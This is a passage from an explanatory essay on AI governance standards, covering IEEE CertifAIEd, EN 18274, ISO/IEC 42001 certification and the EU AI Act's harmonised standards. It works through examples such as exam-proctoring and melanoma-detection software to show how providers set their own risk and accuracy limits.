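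The evidence doesn't always match the requirement. Users must be able to challenge a decision "effectively and efficiently", but the required evidence is a mechanism for challenging decisions, so an assessor can confirm that a complaints form exists without learning whether a complaint ever succeeds. Companies must also avoid discrimination and make the system accessible to people with disabilities. The nine types of evidence under that heading include consent documents and information about major shareholders, but no test of bias or accessibility, although CertifAIEd has separate criteria on bias. The scores are also loosely defined, since a 3 means that a system "meets" the baseline requirements and a 4 that it "sustains" them.

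Fixed criteria can conflict with what a team learned from its stakeholders. One mandatory requirement is to log the system's behaviour for every input and regularly send the logs to a central server for audit. For the tutor, this could mean copying children's private questions to another computer. The logs would help an investigator, but they might be what the pupils had asked the company not to keep. IEEE allows assessors to adapt the criteria to a sector or culture, so someone still has to decide which concern matters more for this product.

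### EN 18274: standardising the ethicist

If so much depends on judgement, a standards body can try to ensure that competent people exercise it. According to IEEE, one branch of CertifAIEd offers professionals training in its four subjects and a credential if they pass an exam. Europe now also has a standard for the profession, EN 18274:2026. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), took effect on 17 August 2026. DIN's German edition (2026), dated October, lists a JTC 21 working group on foundational and societal aspects as the responsible committee.

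EN 18274 sorts an AI ethicist's competences into knowledge, skills and attitudes, and links them to the tasks of the job. It contains requirements and recommendations. According to BSI's summary (2026), it also covers how the role fits into companies, government agencies and non-profit organisations. The Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation for it, so it is apparently not a harmonised standard.

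An examiner could test knowledge of fundamental rights with written questions, and skills by having candidates work through a case like the tutor's. Attitudes are harder to assess, because a candidate can describe the right attitude without having it. The standard requires ethicists to have a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights, which is itself a value choice. This gives them a common starting point, whereas teams following IEEE 7000 consider the values of the culture where people will use the system.

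Two fully qualified ethicists could still disagree about whether teachers should read the tutor's conversations. Training makes them more likely to remember the child-protection officer and to notice when a control has nothing to do with privacy, but it gives them no authority over the product. An ethicist employed by the company may find that managers have already promised schools full access to the conversations.

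## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, places duties on an organisation's managers, who might otherwise ignore an AI ethicist's advice. It is a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, handles risk and reviews itself. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can follow it and pay an outside certifier to confirm that it does. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text unchanged.

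The standard shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. A company already certified to one of those standards can therefore extend its existing procedures to cover AI.

### What the organisation has to do

The table summarises the main requirements and the decisions they leave to the organisation.

| Step | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
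|---|---|---|
| Scope | Identify its role, the people with an interest in its AI, and what they require | Which of those requirements to address, and which activities to include |
| Policy | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The principles in the policy |
| Risk assessment | Analyse possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies | Which risks are acceptable |
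| Impact assessment | Document how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies | Which outsiders see the results |
| Controls | Choose measures against the risks and justify the choice | Which measures to use |
| Internal audit and management review | Check the system at planned intervals and correct the causes of failures | How often to do this |

The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. It doesn't have to include a commitment to fairness. An annex lists fairness, privacy, safety and transparency among the objectives an organisation might adopt, but the list isn't binding. The word "ethics" appears in a note about an organisation's surroundings but in none of the requirements.

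The organisation assesses possible harm in two ways. The risk assessment starts from whatever could help the organisation achieve its AI objectives or prevent it from doing so, while the impact assessment starts from the people and societies affected. The organisation has to "consider" the impact assessment when carrying out the risk assessment. ASB 018 uses the same verb for DNA laboratories, which could meet that requirement without measuring how a problem affected their error rates.

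The standard also requires a risk assessment process designed so that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". This nearly amounts to requiring reliability and validity, but the standard doesn't prescribe a test of either, such as having two teams assess the same system separately. Objectives must be measurable only "if practicable", so a company can adopt fairness as an objective without quantifying it.

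### Choosing controls and leaving them out

A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. The standard lists 38 controls in nine groups, covering topics such as policy, data, impact assessment and suppliers. An organisation does not have to use them all and can design its own. It first decides which controls it needs to manage its risks, then checks the list for any it has missed.

The result is a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each control. An organisation can justify leaving out a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no law or contract requires it. Management must also approve the risks that remain.

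Suppose an ambulance service buys software that transcribes emergency calls. The ambulance service could leave out the control on documenting system design, because the supplier designs the software. An auditor could check this against the contract and ask whether the service's own staff had modified the software.

The supplier might try to leave out the control that gives outsiders a way to report harm, arguing that its risk assessment rated transcription errors as minor. An auditor who finds a folder of complaints about wrong addresses can reject that argument. If there are no complaints and the rating is merely lenient, the auditor has less basis for challenging it, because the supplier wrote both the assessment and the criteria for an acceptable risk.

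A second annex explains how to put each control into practice. ISO and IEC label it "normative", which usually marks a binding part of a standard, but organisations only have to consider this guidance. They can replace it with their own approach without having to justify it.

### One control, from text to evidence

Control A.6.2.4, on testing, requires the organisation to document how it will verify and validate its AI system, and the criteria for using those checks. For the transcription software, the evidence might look like this.

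| Part of the control | Evidence the company could show | What the auditor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | A plan to compare the software's output with human transcripts of 2,000 calls | Do the recordings include background noise and a range of accents? |
| Criteria | A limit of 10% wrong words, which a manager approved before the test | Who chose 10%, and on what grounds? |
| Use of the criteria | A test report and a signed release form | Did the company test the same version that it released? |

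Suppose the software gets 7% of words wrong for nine-tenths of callers and 17% wrong for the remaining tenth, who have a strong regional accent. If all calls contain about the same number of words, the overall error rate is:

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 17% = 8%

The software meets the company's limit, although it serves some callers much worse than others. A competitor that set its limit at 25% could conform too. The guidance mentions "acceptable error rates" and the choice of representative test data, but the organisation sets the numbers.

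The auditor has a stronger case if the company's documents contradict each other. If the impact assessment lists callers with strong accents as a group at risk, and the company planned to test their calls separately, the auditor can ask for the results. If there are none, the company has failed to carry out its own plan. If the company never noticed the risk, it has no such plan, but the auditor could still object that the impact assessment left out the setting in which people use the software, since the standard requires the company to take that into account.

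The control's binding sentence requires a company only to define and document the tests. The advice to evaluate the system against the criteria is in the guidance. But a company could not safely skip the test, because a separate control on deployment requires it to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met" before release.

### The certification audit and the rules for certifiers

Certifiers of any management system follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which divides the first audit into two stages. In the first stage, auditors read the scope, policy, assessments and statement of applicability, and judge whether the organisation is ready for the second. In the second stage, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documented procedures. For an AI management system, useful records include test reports, incident logs, training records, internal audits and minutes of management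 reviews.

If the auditors find that the organisation has not fulfilled a requirement (a nonconformity), it has to deal with the problem and its cause. People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. Smaller surveillance audits follow at least once a year, and a full recertification after three years. According to the certificate of Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, the on-site audit ended on 2 April 2026, the certifier decided a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

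ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), also known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for AI that cover conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the use of outside experts, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. A binding annex deals with how long an audit should take, which matters because certifiers compete for clients and short audits are cheaper. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff.

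These rules appeared in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, which certifiers were already auditing against. Accreditation bodies then had to add them to their own checks. In India, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers seeking accreditation, marks the added requirements in red. ISO (2025) expects ISO/IEC 42006 to make audits consistent and credible. It should help exclude auditors who know nothing about AI, but two well-qualified auditors could still disagree about whether an impact assessment was thorough enough.

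### Who holds a certificate, and what it attests

Amazon Web Services announced accredited certification in November 2024 for four AI services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later, it reported a surveillance audit with no findings. The certifier SGS issued its first certificate to AI Clearing, which uses AI to analyse infrastructure projects, according to SGS's *World’s First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management* (2025). Both developers and users of AI can qualify. Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023*, for example, presents Dubai Police as a certified client.

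A certificate attests that, at the time of the audit, the organisation's management system met the standard's requirements within a stated scope. It does not cover whether any product is accurate or fair. The AWS certificate, for example, covers how the company manages four services, so a customer who wants to know how often Amazon Transcribe transcribes speech incorrectly still needs test results.

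A certificate's scope can also be narrower than a buyer assumes. Auditdata's certificate covers its use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, along with consulting and internal processes. That wording doesn't clearly include AI features in the products it sells. The certificate refers to version 02 of the company's statement of applicability, so a buyer would need that document to find out which controls the company left out. But the standard requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

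Scattered announcements can't show how common certification is. ISO's annual survey indicates the scale for older standards. An infographic from GlobalSTD (2025) gives 2024 totals of 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 676,232 for the environmental management standard ISO 14001, but does not list ISO/IEC 42001. The survey's next edition counts only accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, so it excludes those from certifiers without accreditation.

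Europe has also adopted the text as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records that the Slovenian edition came out in May. Adoption does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A separate standard, EN 18286, covers the Act's quality-management duties.

An organisation that wants guidance without a certificate can use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policy and responsibilities), map (understand the system and its context), measure (assess the risks) and manage (act on them). It also describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Much of this overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, which refers readers to the framework for descriptions of roles. The main difference is that the framework is voluntary guidance, with no "shall" statements for a certifier to audit. That makes it easier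 to adapt, but outsiders have no certificate to check when a company claims to follow it. Gornet and Maxwell think its wide circulation could pre-empt specifically European frameworks.

### Do management standards change what organisations do?

The certifier Bureau Veritas lists reduced AI risks, better decisions, greater efficiency and "competitive market differentiation" among the benefits of ISO/IEC 42001. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025) presents the standard as a way to establish trust, transparency and control. Both firms earn money from certification, so their claims need independent support.

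Certification could plausibly improve a company's records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, which leaves auditors without details of how a company collected its data or tested its system. Many of the standard's 38 controls require records of this kind. An outside audit can also reassure people who distrust a company's internal audit, whose results they rarely see.

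Certification could also help buyers, who know less than sellers do. In *AI Certification* (2021), Peter Cihon and colleagues argue that it can reduce this information asymmetry and reward companies that put ethical principles into practice. How much a buyer learns depends on how many badly run companies also pass. Suppose half of 100 suppliers manage AI well. If 45 of the good suppliers and 30 of the bad ones are certified, a certified supplier has a 60% chance of being good, compared with 50% for one picked at random. If only five bad ones are certified, the chance rises to 90%.

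Cihon and colleagues warn that certification can fail in two ways. A company may get certified without adopting the required practices, or it may follow them faithfully without achieving their goal. Studies of older management standards have found signs of both failures, as well as real improvements.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David Levine and Michael Toffel, used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not. The adopters were far more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and average earnings grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely both to adopt the standard and to survive.

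In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution. They found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than others did, after accounting for earlier emissions and compliance records. This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, which, like ISO 14001, lets organisations set their own targets.

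Olivier Boiral reached a less favourable conclusion in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, a 2007 study of nine certified organisations. He found that much of the adoption was ceremonial, with procedures that existed largely to satisfy auditors and had little connection to daily work. Nine cases can't show how common this is, but interviews can reveal empty procedures that would not show up in a large data set. The two ISO 14001 studies are compatible, because certified facilities can improve on average even if some do little more than keep up the paperwork.

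Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation preparing for an audit produces records that auditors can check. The transcription company, for example, might write a longer test plan when its callers would gain more from better recordings of regional accents.

The evidence from factories transfers only partly to AI. Potoski and Prakash could use emissions data that did not depend on the certificate, but AI companies rarely publish anything comparable. A convincing study of ISO/IEC 42001 would follow certified and uncertified companies, starting before certification, and compare outcomes such as error rates, complaints and incidents. A survey of certified companies' satisfaction would be cheaper but less reliable, because those companies have already paid for the certificate and have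 reason to defend it.

### When people read a certificate as a guarantee

Some certified companies claim more for the standard than its text supports. G-P (2026), which sells global hiring services, announced its certificate under a headline about "Setting the Global Standard for Trust and Ethical AI". The South African security company Snode Technologies writes in *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026) that the framework ensures AI systems are "ethical, transparent, compliant and continuously monitored". The standard's introduction makes a more modest claim, that an organisation that conforms can "generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

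These announcements are good evidence that sellers overclaim, but they don't show that buyers believe them. Gornet and Maxwell expect buyers to misread "ethical" certificates, based on a comparison with the CE mark. They cite Pendra, a glucose monitor that carried the mark but proved unreliable for people with diabetes. The comparison is plausible, but a survey of how people interpret real AI certificates would be stronger evidence.

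If customers mistake the certificate for proof of ethical conduct, a company gets the commercial benefit whether or not its practices change. This gives companies a reason to adopt standards symbolically. Gornet and Maxwell connect this to ethics washing, the use of ethical language to improve a company's image or avoid regulation.

The simplest remedy is to state the limits on the certificate itself. Auditdata's certificate states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". Certifiers could also require every announcement of a certification to give its scope and say that the product itself is not certified. Most consumers would never read a published statement of applicability, but professional buyers could use it to see whether a supplier had left out a control, such as the one on reporting harm.

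A buyer could ask for a test of the product as well as the management certificate. ISO notes that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of broader schemes for certifying AI products, processes or services. For the transcription software, such a scheme could include a maximum error rate for each group of callers, and someone other than the supplier would have to set that limit.

Gornet and Maxwell want certification to come with legal liability and a way for injured people to seek redress, and they insist that a certification mark should not change an operator's responsibility for a discriminatory decision. They also warn that fault is harder to prove once a company has demonstrated conformity. If an ambulance went to the wrong street because the software incorrectly transcribed a caller's accented speech, the supplier could produce its certificate, its test plan and an overall error rate within the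 limit it had set. The caller's family would have to persuade a court that the limit was too lenient, or that the supplier should have tested that accent separately.

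## The European standards for the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 will make similar work compulsory for companies that sell high-risk AI systems in Europe. The Act describes in broad terms what these companies have to do and relies on harmonised standards for the detail. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing those standards. As of October 2026, the European Commission had cited only one of them in the EU's Official Journal.

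### Broad duties in the Act, detail in the standards

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The Act lists high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants, monitoring students during exams and deciding who receives public benefits. AI is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as an MRI scanner.

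As under New York's hiring law, companies have some say over whether the rules apply to them. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, makes a component's safety function depend on the purpose its provider intends. A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite falling within a listed use, if it documents its reasons and registers the system.

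Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, inform the organisations that use the system and make human oversight possible. Article 15 also requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", but doesn't define "appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that EU product law usually states the required result and leaves the technical means to standards, so legislators don't have to amend the law whenever technology changes. Providers may prove compliance without following the standards, and in most cases they assess their own systems.

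### From Article 17 to a cited standard

Only the requirement on quality management, in Article 17, has a cited standard so far. The article requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting, and to state who is responsible for them.

The European standards began with a formal request from the European Commission. The current version, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas and requires CEN and CENELEC to address every element of Article 17 for quality management. Where applicable, it also calls for "objectively verifiable criteria", the phrase that ISO/IEC's drafting rules use to define a requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 could not fulfil the request because, according to the Commission, its goals and definitions do not match those of the Act.

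JTC 21's experts then wrote a draft, prEN 18286 ("pr" marks a draft). Commission officials attend the committee's meetings to check that its work fits the Act, but they do not write the text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced that the public enquiry would start within weeks. At this stage, anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

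The formal vote on EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), closed on 11 June 2026, according to its catalogue entry. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October. The Commission checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it.

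Once EN 18286 is cited, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts its quality management meets Article 17 has to prove that it doesn't. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, which an annex has to match to its clauses. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, expected the standard to cover Article 17. A provider could therefore have a presumption in its favour on quality management and still have to prove that its system is accurate enough.

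The consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286, expects the standard to strengthen safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it praises the standard for turning legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify. This fairly describes what auditors gain, but the effect on consumers is still unknown because the duties that EN 18286 supports do not apply yet.

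### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed the deadline. On 23 June 2025, the Commission replaced its request with one due on 31 August, ten weeks later, and the two organisations missed that deadline too. The new request had given them two months to update their work plan, so they could have submitted it about a week before the standards were due.

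In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up their work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive result, the draft can skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 will deal with any comments in the next version. EN 18286 still went to a formal vote. The committee also set strict time limits for resolving comments on drafts.

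Legislators then postponed the rules themselves. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for the listed uses would have taken effect. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

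The table shows how far standardisation had progressed on each subject. It combines Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg's official quality portal, with later entries from standards catalogues.

| Subject | Article of the Act | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | At enquiry since May; German consultation closed on 11 November |
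| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development in July |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Draft listed in Germany with the date November 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | At enquiry since 28 May |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | No general draft in the July overview | Unclear |
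| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | At enquiry since May |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development in July |

The dates for logging and cybersecurity come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). The dates for the German editions come from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026).

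The drafts also depend on each other while they are still changing. The May draft on risk management lists one other document that a provider needs to apply it, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. JTC 21 has since split that document into three, and only the part on logging had reached enquiry by the summer.

### Risk management: objective criteria without acceptable levels

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that JTC 21 finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The version released for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but its scope states that the document does not specify acceptable levels of risk. Article 9 of the Act likewise requires the remaining risks to be acceptable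 and the tests to use thresholds set in advance, but contains no thresholds.

The draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider first sets its risk criteria, then identifies hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse. It estimates each risk, adds controls, and compares the remaining risk with the criteria.

Suppose two companies license the same program, which watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags suspected cheating. Each sells it under its own name, so each is a provider. University staff review every flagged recording and decide whether to call the student to a disciplinary hearing. In a test, 10,000 volunteers sit a mock exam without cheating. The program flags 200 of them, and the reviewers clear 180. The other 20, or 2 in 1,000, would wrongly face a hearing.

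| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| View of the harm | Serious, because a hearing can delay a degree | Moderate, because the student can appeal |
| Limit set before the test | 1 wrongful hearing per 1,000 honest students | 5 per 1,000 |
| First test result | 2 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
| Response | Requires a second reviewer, who clears half of the remaining cases | Sells the program as it is |
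| Wrongful hearings per 100,000 honest students | 100 | 200 |

Both limits are objective, because any competent assessor could count the hearings. Going by the published scope, both companies could conform, although B's customers would hold twice as many wrongful hearings as A's. Company B could let its result worsen to 5 per 1,000 and still meet its own limit.

The companies also have to decide how to add up risks. The program might wrongly flag students because of poor lighting, a nervous tic, a noisy neighbour or a slow connection. If each of these causes led to 0.5 wrongful hearings per 1,000 students, each would be well within A's limit, but together they would lead to 2 per 1,000, double the limit. To guard against this, the draft requires the provider to also set separate criteria for the overall remaining risk.

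An assessor would not have to accept whatever limit a provider chose. Under the draft, providers are to take account of the "state of the art", defined as what people in the field generally accept as good practice. If every other company required a second reviewer, B would have to explain why it didn't. The draft also has annexes on fundamental rights and on the evidence behind a provider's criteria, but both are informative, so they contain no requirements.

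JTC 21 adapted this approach from product safety. Some of the draft's definitions come from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which also lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. But the maker of a high-risk medical device has to convince an outside body that its levels are defensible, and doctors have long experience of how device failures harm patients. Most providers of AI for the Act's listed uses will assess their own systems, often for harms that nobody has measured before.

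### Bias: differences the provider does not want

StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, reproduces the scope of prEN 18283 in *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. According to this scope, the standard will provide concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and algorithms. This includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) according to their own specification.

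Suppose the exam program loses track of dark-skinned faces in dim rooms and so flags 4% of honest dark-skinned students but only 1.5% of honest light-skinned ones. Company A's specification does not allow flag rates to differ by more than a quarter between skin tones. Company B's specification covers only sex and age, so under it B has no unwanted bias to treat.

B could not rely on this for long, because the scope also places bias "in the context of the AI Act". Article 10 obliges providers to look for bias that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and a difference by skin tone plainly could. The Act therefore settles some of the groups a provider has to consider, but not whether to compare flag rates, wrongful hearings or something else. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measure to use for COMPAS. Neither the Act nor the published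 scope specifies how large a difference is acceptable.

A recent change to the Act may make outside checks easier. Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as students' ethnic origin, which EU law normally forbids organisations to process. The Act made an exception, under strict safeguards, for providers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extends this exception to organisations that use the systems. A university could then examine its own exam records instead of relying on the company's specification.

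### Accuracy and robustness: four choices before a pass mark

Accuracy is harder to standardise than it seems, even though a tester can count wrong answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate this with software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One such app advertised 99.8% accuracy, but because melanoma is rare, a program that always returned "no melanoma" could score about as well.

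An invented example shows the effect. Of 100,000 people, 200 have melanoma.

| | Always answers "no" | Program M | Program N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| Healthy people wrongly sent to a specialist | 0 | 5,000 | 600 |
| Accuracy (correct answers as a share of all answers) | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Precision (share of referred people who have melanoma) | None referred | 3.5% | 16.7% |

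The useless program has the best accuracy. M has the best recall and N the best precision, so a provider can change the winner by changing the metric. It could instead combine the two kinds of error by deciding that a missed melanoma is *U* times as bad as an unnecessary referral. M misses 20 melanomas and N misses 80, so M does less harm overall if:

20*U* + 5,000 < 80*U* + 600

This is true when *U* is greater than about 73. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment should prefer M, and someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad should prefer N. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such number assumes one can weigh a patient's death against the efficient use of a health service, which some ethicists reject.

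Providers also have to make choices about the test data. A test set can have the right proportions of women, older people and each ethnic group, yet include very few older Black women. Small samples also leave the result uncertain. If a test set contains 20 melanomas and the program finds 18, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. A provider that requires recall of at least 85% has to decide whether the measured figure or the lower end of that range must reach it.

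The limit depends on how a hospital will use the software. Software that replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist should do better than dermatologists, but a lower level of performance may be enough if it only gives family doctors extra help. For such reasons, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" for the Act as a whole.

Article 15 also requires robustness, which means coping with errors and unexpected conditions. A tester could photograph the same moles in poor light or with an old phone and measure how far recall drops. The provider would still have to choose which disturbances to test and how large a drop in recall to accept.

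In its request, the Commission leaves most of these choices to providers. It asks for standards that require them to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their accuracy metrics and levels. It also asks for metrics and defined levels for particular kinds of system, but only where justified. An earlier Portail Qualité overview listed a general draft on accuracy and robustness as prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, that number belonged to the draft on transparency, and the overview's selection of main projects included no general draft on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 may be continuing the work under another number. It is also drafting a narrower standard on evaluating computer vision, prEN 18281.

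### Should the standards set acceptable levels?

The strongest reason for standards to leave required levels open is that the right level depends on how a system is used. For the melanoma software, a single minimum recall would be too low for a program that replaces dermatologists and perhaps needlessly high for one that assists family doctors. A common number would make even less sense across job applications, border control and power grids.

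Another reason is that voters did not choose the members of JTC 21 to answer political questions, such as how many honest students a university may wrongly accuse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standards committees usually avoid hard questions of value. The committee's lack of a mandate is a good argument against letting it set the limit, but not for letting the provider set it. The legislature wrote "appropriate" and left the detail to standards, and the draft standard on risk management leaves the decision to the provider. The provider, which has the most to gain from a lenient limit, therefore makes the political choice first, and a court may review it years later.

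Fixed levels would help buyers. Without them, a university comparing companies A and B would learn from their declarations of conformity that both manage risk, but not that one program produces twice as many wrongful hearings as the other. Fixed levels would also protect careful companies. A's customers have to pay for a second reviewer, so B can offer a cheaper product with the same legal status.

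Enforcement is an even stronger reason for a legal maximum. If the Commission cites the risk-management standard and B follows it, B is presumed to conform, and an authority that objects to B's limit has to show that B does not comply. If the law set a maximum of 1 wrongful hearing per 1,000, the authority could repeat the test and count. Without a maximum, it has to argue that 5 per 1,000 is unreasonable, using evidence that is mostly in B's files. B has a strong reason to contest that argument, because fines can reach €15 million.

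A fixed level has its own drawback, since companies can treat it as a target. If the law allowed 5 wrongful hearings per 1,000, company A might drop its second reviewer. Regulators can reduce this danger by tightening the limit as products improve, but only if they can revise it quickly.

The best compromise, close to what Bisconti and Galisai propose, is to set levels for narrow uses in which people agree on the harm and know how to test for it. The Commission's request allows specifications for particular sectors, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 says the Commission should ask for documents that combine the AI Act's standards with those for regulated products. A public authority should choose the numbers, and standards committees should supply the test methods. The 2024 Act makes this possible in some cases by letting the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards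 it requested are late or inadequate. For other uses, a standard could at least require providers to publish their limits and results in a common format, so that university buyers could see the difference between A and B even if both remained legal.

### The danger of standardising too early

Standards work best when they record methods that engineers have already tried. The Commission assumes that such methods exist, since it requested standards based on the state of the art and excluded research that is still experimental. Lift standards can draw on decades of accepted practice, but standards for judging whether exam software harms fundamental rights may have to rely on the recent practice of a few companies.

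A standard can then make a poor method permanent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers mostly test models to see which is best, while compliance with the Act depends on whether a system is good enough for a particular use. A committee that adopted accuracy, the most familiar metric, could have approved the melanoma program that finds no melanomas. Moral benchmarks carry the same risk, since a pass mark based on MoReBench's original scoring criteria would have failed models because of how the test was worded.

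The presumption of conformity protects companies that follow a cited standard even after better methods appear. Revision may be slow, since almost three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request and its first citation. The accelerated procedure also allows a draft to skip the formal vote and be published with faults that commenters have already reported. JTC 21 has promised to start work on the next version immediately after publication, but if the Commission cited the faulty text, companies could rely on it in the meantime.

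Waiting has drawbacks too. It leaves providers and authorities without the comparable evidence that standards make possible, and people assessed by high-risk systems without the Act's main protections until at least December 2027.

Process requirements are the safer choice for a first version, because an instruction to set limits before testing will still be sensible in five years, while a particular error rate or test set may not be. This is the best defence of prEN 18228 in its present form, but it only justifies leaving the numbers out for now. The Commission can cite only part of a standard, so it could withhold the presumption of conformity from clauses that rest on untested methods.

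### General-purpose models: a code instead of a standard

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, well before those for high-risk systems. Harmonised standards could give providers of these models a presumption of conformity too, but the European Parliamentary Research Service reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. The Commission refers companies to a voluntary code of practice instead.

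A code suits a field where methods change every few months, because its authors can revise it without national votes. Following a code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, so the company has less legal certainty, but an authority is freer to ask whether the company's measures work.

The code leaves much to interpretation, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) illustrates. The report covers one commitment, which sets out who in a company is responsible for systemic risks (broadly, large-scale risks from the most capable models). Companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk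 culture".

The report interprets these duties from the code's wording, context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities. An auditor could use the checklist to confirm that a company had named someone for each responsibility. Auditors would find it much harder to agree on whether the company's risk culture was healthy or how much computing power was enough.

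## The dispute over who writes the European standards

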